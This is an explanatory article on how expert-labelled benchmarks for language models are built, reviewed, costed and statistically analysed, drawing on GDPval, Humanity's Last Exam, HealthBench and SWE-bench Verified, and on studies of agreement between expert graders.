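# Expert-Labelled Evaluation Datasets for Language Models: Labelling, Synthetic Scaling, Upkeep and Contamination

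## What an expert-labelled evaluation dataset is

An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give a language model to measure what it can do. The dataset is expert-labelled when qualified specialists, such as doctors, lawyers, mathematicians or engineers, supply the correct answers or grade the model's responses. Developers and their customers use the scores to choose between models and decide what to deploy, so the source and accuracy of the labels matter a good deal.

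### The parts of a test item

In an invented example, a question asks how many millilitres of paracetamol syrup make one dose for a 20 kg child, if the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. A pharmacist calculates that the child needs 300 mg and that each millilitre contains 24 mg, so the dose is 12.5 ml. A model responds that the child needs 300 mg and that 300 divided by 120 gives 2.5 ml. The response is clear and gets the first step right, but it treats 120 mg as the content of 1 ml of syrup instead of 5 ml. Its answer is therefore too low by a factor of five, and the grader gives it 0.

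A *test item* consists of the question and whatever the grader uses to mark the response. The pharmacist's 12.5 ml is the *answer key*. In other subjects, the key may be a full reference solution or a set of tests that software has to pass. An *expert label* is any judgement by a qualified specialist: a reference answer, a grade, or a preference between two responses. The grader may be a person, a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or a second language model, which is called an *automatic grader*. The tested model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

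### Three formats

The syrup problem is a **closed question**, with one answer that a program can check. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a large set of academic questions, works this way. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 80% of its questions require an exact answer and 20% are multiple choice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Closed questions save money because the specialist works only at the start, and grading afterwards costs almost nothing. But the program checks only the final answer, so blind guessing among five options earns a fifth of the marks on average, and a response that reaches 12.5 ml by faulty reasoning earns as much as a sound one.

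Now suppose a parent writes that the same child has a fever and asks what to do. Many different replies could be right, so for an **open response** like this one the specialist writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the grader marks separately. The criteria here include whether the response gives the dose as 12.5 ml, states how long to wait before the next one, asks whether the child has already had another medicine containing paracetamol, and names the symptoms that call for a doctor. Some rubrics record more than yes or no. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) marked emotional-support responses on nine criteria, each first as present or absent and then, if present, for severity from 1 to 4. The two steps distinguish a grader who missed a behaviour from one who noticed it but misjudged its strength. A response can meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous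 sentence that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate.

In the remaining format, an expert compares a model's **finished piece of work with a professional's**. Suppose a hospital wants a dosing chart for its children's ward. A pharmacist makes one, a model makes another, and a second pharmacist picks the better one without knowing which is which. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) follows this pattern and draws on the work of 44 occupations. The score is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model's work is judged better (some reports add ties). This format is the closest to real employment, but it is also the most expensive to run because specialists must judge each new model's work. The score is purely relative, so a chart can win even if both contain errors.

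### Why specialists do the labelling

Labelling used to be unskilled work. Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the AI training company Invisible Technologies, described early labelling to Fast Company Middle East as "commodity labeling, like cat/dog, cat/dog, cat/dog". Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a cat, so companies bought labels from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that crowds still do well at simple image labelling and judging sentiment, but fail at tasks that need domain knowledge. Their company, Forum AI, builds expert-based grading systems, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Other researchers' results mostly support it.

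Models learned to sound right before they were reliably right, which makes their answers hard to evaluate. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that laypeople rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.08) across individual answers between how well an answer kept to the question and whether it was correct. A rater who goes by relevance and polish may grade consistently, but the grades will have little to do with whether the answers get the law right.

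Lay raters also miss things that trained raters notice. Chi and colleagues looked for responses that endorsed a distressed user's own reading of events, and a majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. Experts and lay raters differ even on ordinary prose. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that, in a set of 1,600 news summaries rated by both groups, crowd workers barely distinguished four separate qualities that the experts told apart. On fluency, the crowd agreed with the experts less often than would be expected by chance. Reading a news summary takes no specialist knowledge, so this difference probably comes from the experts' practice at judging text.

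Hiring has also shifted towards specialists. In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 data annotators while shrinking its team of generalists, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). At the same time it announced a plan to increase its number of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance tenfold, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). By August 2026 the start-up Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported. Mercor sells training data as well as tests, so the figure is better evidence of demand for professional judgement than of spending on evaluation.

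Qualified experts do not always produce good labels. Goldfarb and colleagues use a condition that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in 2009: expert intuition can be trusted when the subject has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results meets that condition, but a forecaster of distant political events does not. Readers of a benchmark also often cannot tell how well its labellers were prepared. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from research papers. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for only 18.7%.

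### Validity and reliability

*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim about ability that someone draws from it. Full marks on 300 syrup calculations support the claim that a model can convert doses, but not the claim that it can safely advise parents. Bean and colleagues give the subtler example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how the model handles larger numbers, even though nothing is wrong with any single question.

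*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement, or a second grader, gives the same result. Researchers often report it as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for the agreement graders would reach by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the graders disagree systematically.

Grades can be highly reliable and still all be wrong. Suppose the pharmacist mistakenly enters 2.5 ml as the answer key instead of 12.5 ml. Three graders then mark a hundred responses against that key and agree on every one. Alpha is 1, but each response of 12.5 ml gets a 0. Adding another grader would not help, because they would use the same key.

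Automatic graders can all make the same error of judgement. In one case from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five of them gave an English learner's essay level 1 for grammar, while both trained human raters gave it level 2. Anyone who saw only the five matching grades would have had no reason to doubt them. The description of level 1 referred to errors "throughout" without specifying how many that meant. The human raters could draw on their training for a sense of what such pupils normally write, but the automatic graders had only the wording.

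Poor reliability is a problem in itself. If two pharmacists give different grades to the same advice half the time, a model's score depends heavily on which of them graded it.

### A score is an estimate

A dataset holds only some of the questions that specialists could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats its items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of what the model would get on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays. For items marked simply right or wrong it is

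√( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of items. Take 300 items and a score of 60%. Then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, dividing by 300 gives 0.0008, and the square root is about 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here about 5.5 points, so the plausible range runs from roughly 54.5% to 65.5%.

That margin is larger than many of the differences that people argue about. If a second model scores 64% on a separate sample of 300 items, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so its four-point lead has a margin of error of nearly 8. Miller recommends giving both models the same items and comparing them question by question, which narrows the margin because both tend to get the same hard items wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin falls to about 5.5 points, and the lead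 is still not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

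Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so getting from 2.8 points to 1.4 means 1,200 items instead of 300, and a specialist has to write or check each one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Expert-labelled sets stay small for this reason, and the standard error formula starts to fail on small sets. If a model gets all 20 items right, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero, even though 20 items are too few to be certain of the model's accuracy. The paper recommends other methods for sets of fewer than a few hundred items, including the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%.

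The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Ten versions of the syrup problem with different weights and strengths are closer to one item than to ten, since a model that can do one can probably do the rest. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates.

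### What the standard error leaves out

These calculations cover only the random error that comes from which items happen to be sampled. Other faults push a score in one direction, and adding more items of the same kind does not correct them.

A *label error* is an answer key or grade that is wrong by the standards of the field, like the 2.5 ml above. It causes correct responses to be marked wrong and mistaken responses that match it to be marked right. If 15 of 300 items have faulty keys, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95%, and one that reproduces the faulty answers can score higher. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports label error rates of 6% to 21% in the existing datasets it examined.

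*Expert disagreement* is a difference of opinion between competent specialists that their field's standards do not settle. For example, doctors may disagree over whether a feverish but cheerful child needs paracetamol. If the answer key records one doctor's view, a model's score partly measures how closely its answers match that doctor's school of thought.

A *synthetic item* is one that a language model wrote entirely or mostly. Bean and colleagues found model-generated items in 31% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The model that writes the items can introduce its own mistakes into the answer key, or write questions so similar to one another that a high score on them does not indicate good performance on the questions people actually ask.

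*Contamination* is a model's exposure to test items, their answers or close equivalents before or during the test. If the syrup problem was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer of 12.5 ml from memory, but fail if the child's weight is changed to 24 kg and the answer becomes 15 ml. Its score then overstates its ability to calculate doses.

A test is *saturated* when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites saturation as the reason for creating a new test, since models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older and widely used exam. On separate samples of 300 items, scores of 95% and 97% differ by less than the margin of error. Even when that margin is small, a ranking based on such high scores can mislead, because a few wrong answers in the key may account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

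## How experts write test items and grade answers

Making an expert-labelled dataset usually takes five steps. The organisers recruit and vet specialists, the specialists write items, other people review the items, the writers revise them, and somebody grades the models' output. Organisers differ mainly in which steps they pay for. OpenAI paid for all five for GDPval, its set of professional tasks from October 2025, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe each step in detail.

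### GDPval from recruitment to grading

To choose which occupations to test, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within them, it picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mainly at a computer, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks were digital. OpenAI used its own model GPT-4o to classify the tasks. The resulting 44 occupations include nursing, law and journalism, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

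Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a résumé that showed promotions and management responsibility. They then went through a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set, and the experts had 14 years' experience on average. Every occupation had at least five qualified professionals for its 30 tasks. In an occupation with only five, each person would have written about six tasks, so the set may reflect the habits of a few workplaces and tells us less about the occupation than tasks from 30 people would.

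Each GDPval task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished piece of work. The expert supplies both, basing them on work from the job. The deliverable later serves as the human work against which models' outputs are compared. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues say they take a professional seven hours on average, though their summary table gives a mean of 8.6 hours. The median is 4 hours, but a few very long tasks, the longest taking 605 hours, raise both averages.

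Each submission first went through an automatic check. OpenAI's models flagged tasks that did not fit the occupation, lacked files or looked like five minutes' work. Writers could ignore these flags, and the models changed nothing themselves. Human review then had at least three stages:

1. A generalist confirmed that the task met the project's requirements.
2. Someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was typical of the job, and whether a colleague could complete it with the information provided.
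3. A third reviewer sent comments back to the writer until the task was good enough.

Each task went through at least three reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between. Most of the reviewers also wrote tasks. At first, OpenAI's researchers read every task themselves. They then trained people whose work was consistently good as reviewers, and later promoted the best of them to lead reviewer.

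A writer therefore succeeded by producing a task that colleagues recognised as typical and could complete, whether or not models failed it. This is a sensible incentive for a test of ordinary professional work. But clients and managers often leave out much of the information a task requires, and GDPval's reviewers removed most of that difficulty by requiring that a colleague could complete the task from the request alone. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and how to lay out the result, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

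OpenAI used a subset of 220 tasks for grading. A professional from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote down the reasons. Grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, so graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a deliverable. OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

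### Prizes for questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which organised *Humanity's Last Exam*, did much less to vet contributors and relied on vetting their questions. They invited submissions from academics around the world and offered a $500,000 prize pool: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each supplied a question, an answer, a worked explanation, and their name and affiliation.

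Questions had to stump leading models before they reached human reviewers. Text questions were tested on six models, and questions with images on the four that could read them. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and that about 13,000 questions got past the models. Reviewers and organisers cut these to 6,000 candidates, and 2,500 went into the public set. The organisers also kept a private set.

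Reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. The instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question. Reviewers scored submissions from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements, mostly to make the question precise and original, with a single answer. They did not have to check the worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. Checking a graduate-level mathematics problem would nearly always take longer, so often only the contributor was responsible for making sure the answer was correct. In a second round, the organisers and their most careful reviewers picked the final questions.

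Contributors thus competed for money and authorship by finding questions that models got wrong. The filter keeps out easy questions, but it also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because it compares each model's answer with the contributor's and so can't distinguish a wrong key from a very hard question.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have wrong keys. The models solve 850 of the 970 sound questions, and the filter removes them. That leaves 120 sound questions, plus all 30 faulty ones if no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The filter has raised the share of faulty keys from 3% to 20%. Better models would raise it further, because they would solve more of the sound questions and the faulty ones would still pass. A five-minute review offers little protection against this. The organisers'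 guidance warned reviewers that questions which merely stump models "are not necessarily high quality". After release, the organisers paid for reports of errors and had students solve a sample of the questions in full.

ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) vetted its experts closely while asking them for tasks that current models would rarely pass. Its 1,346 tasks cover finance, law, medicine, education and other fields. The experts had to pass an exam in their subject and then a trial assignment, which a senior specialist reviewed. The project accepted at most three prompts from each expert, which limits how far one person's habits can shape the set, and rejected prompts without clear criteria for success. Marking against many criteria also makes a faulty item less damaging, since a single wrong criterion affects only a few points instead of the whole item.

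### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how models respond to people with health questions. In each of its 5,000 simulated conversations, the model has to write the next reply. The 262 physicians who worked on it came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that they produced 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

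*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries points, which can be negative for something a reply should not do. An invented rubric for the feverish child from the previous section might give 8 points for the correct dose of 12.5 ml, 5 for stating how long to wait before the next dose, 3 for asking about other medicines and −6 for suggesting a double dose if the fever persists. A reply that gets the dose and the interval right but suggests doubling earns 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 of 16 possible points, or 44%. If a second physician agreed on every fact about the reply but set the penalty at 10, it would earn only 3 points, or 19%.

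*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having physicians write and weight the criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. *GAPS* offers a competing method that derives rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, so its builders have a stake in the argument, but the objection is fair. A guideline could help establish that doubling the dose is dangerous, though it would help less in deciding whether that deserves 6 points or 10.

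The physicians set out in advance what a good reply contains and what a bad one might get wrong. Their criteria count whether or not models meet them, so this format does not favour wrong keys the way the model filter does, but it does favour whatever the writer thought of.

Physicians also did some grading. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the 262 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same case. The judgements cover only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. They are good evidence of how consistently physicians apply a common standard, but they do not show whether a second physician would accept the thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

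Lawyers have built rubrics in a more structured way. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 850 questions from Chinese legal practice with about 12,500 criteria. Legal experts first agreed on a framework for each type of task, then adapted it to each case. For case analysis, the framework covers the statutes, the facts, the reasoning and the conclusion. Sharing a framework makes it less likely that similar cases are graded by very different standards. Some questions leave out a decisive fact to imitate real clients, and the rubric gives points for asking about it, whereas GDPval's reviewers would probably have sent such a question back to its writer.

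Datasets also differ in whether experts may use a language model to write the rubric. In *Xpertbench*, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria from the prompt and the expert's reference answer. Experts then developed the draft into a full rubric, gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and passed the rubric to a second expert in the same field. Senior specialists spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that the 38 experts behind ProfBench, another professional dataset, could not use a language model at all. A model's draft saves time, but an expert who starts from a plausible list may be less likely to notice missing criteria.

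Scores also depend on how the criteria are combined. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which a model works in a simulated patient-record system on 100 cases with 670 checkpoints. A program checks the state of the records, and a rubric covers the reasoning and documentation. The model must pass every checkpoint in a case to succeed. With about seven checkpoints per case, a model that passes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed in about half of the cases. Under a points system like HealthBench's, with equal weights, it would score 90%.

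### Screening problems that already exist

Experts can also improve a dataset without writing anything new. SWE-bench tests programming with real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to fix the problem. One group of hidden tests fails before the fix and should pass afterwards, and a second group checks that nothing else has broken. The projects' developers had already written the reports, fixes and tests, so the benchmark's builders could create the items with little effort, but the developers had not written this material to test AI.

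OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of this problem. A user of the software library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored one of its settings. After discussing the report, the maintainers decided to retire the setting and warn users. The hidden test therefore checks for the exact wording of that warning. A model sees only the original report, which doesn't mention a warning, so even an excellent repair would fail.

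OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to find such cases. Its engineers first labelled 50 problems carefully, and applicants had to pass a test based on them. This is a more direct check than a résumé because it measures the skill the job requires. The developers then examined 1,699 randomly chosen problems, with three developers rating each one. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified each problem's report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and they could flag any other serious fault. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and dropped every problem that scored 2 or more on either question.

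Taking the harshest rating catches most faults but throws away many good problems. As an illustration with invented error rates, suppose each of the three developers independently misses a real fault 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound problems. All three would miss a fault only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, but OpenAI would lose 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the sound problems. Real developers probably tend to miss the same subtle faults, so the rule would catch fewer faults than this calculation suggests. OpenAI called the filtering "likely to be overzealous".

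The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults ruled out 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 540 problems. OpenAI selected 500 of them, keeping as many of the longer ones as it could.

A single objection was enough to remove a problem. OpenAI could use this rule because it had plenty of spare problems. Discarding two-thirds of GDPval's tasks under the same rule would have wasted thousands of hours of professional work, so it made more sense there to send a faulty task back for revision.

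Strict screening can make a test easier, because small repairs are easier to describe clearly than large ones. The developers estimated that 22% of problems in the original sample would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with 9% of the final 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which is consistent with the screening having removed impossible problems. The shift toward easier problems may still explain part of the increase.

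### What a first version costs

OpenAI has not published the cost of GDPval, and Patwardhan and colleagues call the experts well compensated without giving a rate. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated it from the outside. For each occupation they calculated

30 tasks × 5 reviews × 109/60 hours × mean hourly wage

and added up the results for all 44 occupations. The total is $566,296, or about $430 a task. The formula implies 11,990 hours of work at an average wage of about $47.

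This figure covers only the time spent reviewing tasks. Wan and colleagues left out the time spent writing them because OpenAI had not reported it, and they regard their figure as a probable lower bound. The seven hours a professional needs to complete an average task is a reasonable stand-in for the writing time, since the writer had to supply the finished work. At $47 an hour, that adds about $330, which brings the cost to $760 a task and about $1 million for the set. The true writing time could be longer, because the expert also had to write the request and respond to reviewers, or shorter, if the expert adapted a document from an earlier job.

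The review time is at least as uncertain. The 109 minutes come from the grading stage, where an expert compares finished deliverables. Checking that a task meets the project's rules, as the generalist did in the first stage, probably takes much less. If the average review took 30 minutes, the whole process would cost about as much as the published estimate, even with seven hours of writing. A more realistic wage would raise the cost, because OpenAI chose experienced people from well-known employers, who would normally earn more than the average for their occupation.

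| Assumptions | Hours per task | Cost per task | Cost of 1,320 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviews of 109 minutes, no writing (the published estimate) | 9.1 | $429 | $566,000 |
| The same reviews plus 7 hours of writing | 16.1 | $760 | $1.0 million |
| Five reviews of 30 minutes plus 7 hours of writing | 9.5 | $449 | $592,000 |
| Five reviews of 109 minutes plus 7 hours of writing, at $100 an hour | 16.1 | $1,608 | $2.1 million |

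Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in the estimate as low to medium. They also had a reason to want a high figure, since they were presenting a cheaper alternative with model-written questions, though they concede that GDPval's tasks are better. The cost was probably between half a million and a few million dollars.

*Humanity's Last Exam* was cheaper per item, at least in cash. The prize pool comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions. At most 550 questions could win a prize, so most contributors worked for authorship or out of interest. Each review took three to five minutes, so a question received 3 to 15 minutes of attention in the first round, while a GDPval task probably received several hours. The organisers saved money by leaving the checking to contributors, who had an incentive to get their questions accepted.

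Most of the rating work for SWE-bench Verified went into problems that OpenAI discarded. Developers gave each of 1,699 problems three ratings, which makes 5,097 ratings, or about ten for each of the 500 problems kept. If each rating took half an hour, which is only a guess, the developers spent about five hours rating for every problem in the final set.

The work behind medical and legal rubrics is harder to estimate, but the number of criteria gives a rough idea. The table below is based on an assumed five minutes for an expert to write and check each criterion. That figure is invented, serves only to put the datasets on the same scale, and excludes the time to write the question.

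| Dataset | Items | Criteria per item (mean) | Hours per item at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 5,000 | 9.7 | 0.8 |
| ClinConsensus, Chinese medical cases | 2,500 | 30 | 2.5 |
| PLawBench, Chinese legal questions | 850 | about 15 | 1.2 |
| XpertBench, law | 215 | 18 | 1.5 |
| XpertBench, healthcare | 75 | 16 | 1.3 |

At $100 an hour, a HealthBench conversation would cost about $80 and a ClinConsensus case $250. Both figures double at $200 an hour, which is closer to what a client might pay a lawyer or specialist. Hourly rates are harder to find than the number of hours spent. The start-up Mercor pays its contractors an average of about $133 a day each, but that doesn't give an hourly rate without knowing how many hours they worked. Long documents cost much more, and the labelled legal contracts from the previous section work out at about $3,900 each.

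Blind comparison by experts adds a grading cost for every new model. For GDPval, each model produced three deliverables for each of 220 tasks, and three graders judged each deliverable, which makes 1,980 judgements per model. Patwardhan and colleagues value 109 minutes of grading at $86. If each judgement took that long, a full evaluation would cost about $170,000 for one model and $1.2 million for the seven they tested. The actual cost may have been lower, since graders work faster on a task they have seen before and could rank several deliverables at once. Grading seven models on these 220 tasks may still have cost as much as creating all 1,320 tasks in the dataset.

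## When qualified experts disagree

An analyst who values a company forecasts its accounts, then converts the forecast cash into a present value using a discount rate, the yearly return investors would want for taking the risk. If assets in the forecast balance sheet do not equal liabilities plus equity, the analyst has made an error that any accountant can confirm by adding up the columns. But no accounting rule sets the discount rate, so analysts must use their judgement. A company expected to earn $10 million a year forever is worth $125 million at a rate of 8% and about $105 million at 9.5%, and competent analysts can defend either rate.

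*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 137 professional valuations of 65 companies, each against another analyst's valuation of the same company, as if that were the answer key. In the median pair, only a third of the quantities fell within the usual tolerances. The discount rates were within half a percentage point of each other in 13% of pairs. The risk-free rate, which analysts can largely read off the market, matched in 66%. Pairs built from the same year's accounts did no better overall, so out-of-date figures do not explain the gap. A benchmark that used one of these analysts' valuations as its answer key would have failed most of the others.

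Outside accounting, it can be harder to tell disagreement from error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error only if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a technical fault. It cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot responses. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Errors could explain a larger share of disagreements among experts, because taste matters less in most professional grading than in these comparisons.

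### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two graders give the same grade. It makes graders look better than they are when one grade is much more common than the other. Two physicians who each pass 90% of replies at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

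The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people rated how relevant engineering documents were to a search. Two pairs of raters had almost the same raw agreement, 76.7% and 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance gives 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second.

Kappa can also understate how well graders agree. If two careful graders each pass 95% of replies and agree on 92% of them, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Readers therefore need the raw agreement and the pass rate as well.

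Agreement also depends on what experts are asked to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade short answers to exam-style questions. The physicians agreed more on whether an answer was correct (average pairwise kappa 0.61) than on how difficult the question was (alpha 0.21). They could see a reference answer while grading correctness, which probably helped them agree.

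### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

The largest study of expert disagreement in this field is Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench, published in February 2026. It covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time. If every case had exactly two graders, as 94.1% did, random grading at that pass rate would produce disagreement in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5%, so kappa is about 1 − 22.5/35.4, or 0.36. This means they disagreed just over a third less often than chance would predict, which is a modest result for yes-or-no questions.

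Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the labels came from. Their statistical model gave each physician a level of strictness and each criterion a level of difficulty, and calculated how much of the variance each explained:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for a small share of the variation in grades. Pass rates vary across physicians with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so replacing a lenient physician with a strict one would not change most grades. Across criteria, the standard deviation is about 17 points.

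Part of the remaining 81.8% of the variance comes from some replies being better than others, not from disagreement. The model has no term for the case being graded, so it cannot separate the two. For example, if two physicians graded 100 replies on a single criterion and agreed on every one, passing 77 and failing 23, the model would put all of the variance under "everything else", because neither physician is stricter and there is only one criterion.

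Kappa gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When two graders are equally strict, it equals the proportion of variance they share, which is about 36% here. The criterion explains 15.8 points of this. The other 21 points or so, about a quarter of the 81.8%, come from differences between replies that both physicians recognised. That leaves around 61% of the variance for disagreement over particular cases.

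### Whether the ceiling is structural

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", meaning that better rubrics or better sorting of cases would not raise agreement much. Their main evidence is that medical specialty, the wording of the criteria, the length of the reply and numerical representations of the full text all did little to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. But this shows only that these particular features are poor predictors.

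Some of the 61% could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study cannot separate stable differences of opinion from grades that would have changed on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies and repeated their first diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypia, a borderline finding. If HealthBench's graders are even half as inconsistent, averaging the judgements of more graders would remove a good deal of the disagreement.

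The study also found one cause that benchmark builders can do something about. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

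Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement (the ratio of split to unanimous cases) by 2.55. Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty, where medicine has no firm answer, left the odds almost unchanged (multiplied by 1.01), although the confidence interval includes increases of up to 25%. Perhaps doctors can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas play down the effect of missing information because it explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That statistic measures how well the labels predict individual splits, but a benchmark builder would want to know how many splits would disappear if the information were supplied. If the disagreement rate in the 3,420 affected cases fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, there would be about 500 fewer disagreements out of roughly 1,640, a drop of 31%. This estimate is optimistic, because conversations with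 missing context probably differ in other ways too. Physicians disagreed most, on 30.0% of cases, over criteria about whether a reply sought the context it needed, and those criteria may be hard to judge even in a complete conversation. Still, perhaps a third of the disagreement is fixable, so "largely structural" is too strong a description.

The evidence of lasting disagreement is better in psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to mental-health prompts, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales. Reliability on the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings reflected differences between responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on psychosis, suicide and self-harm.

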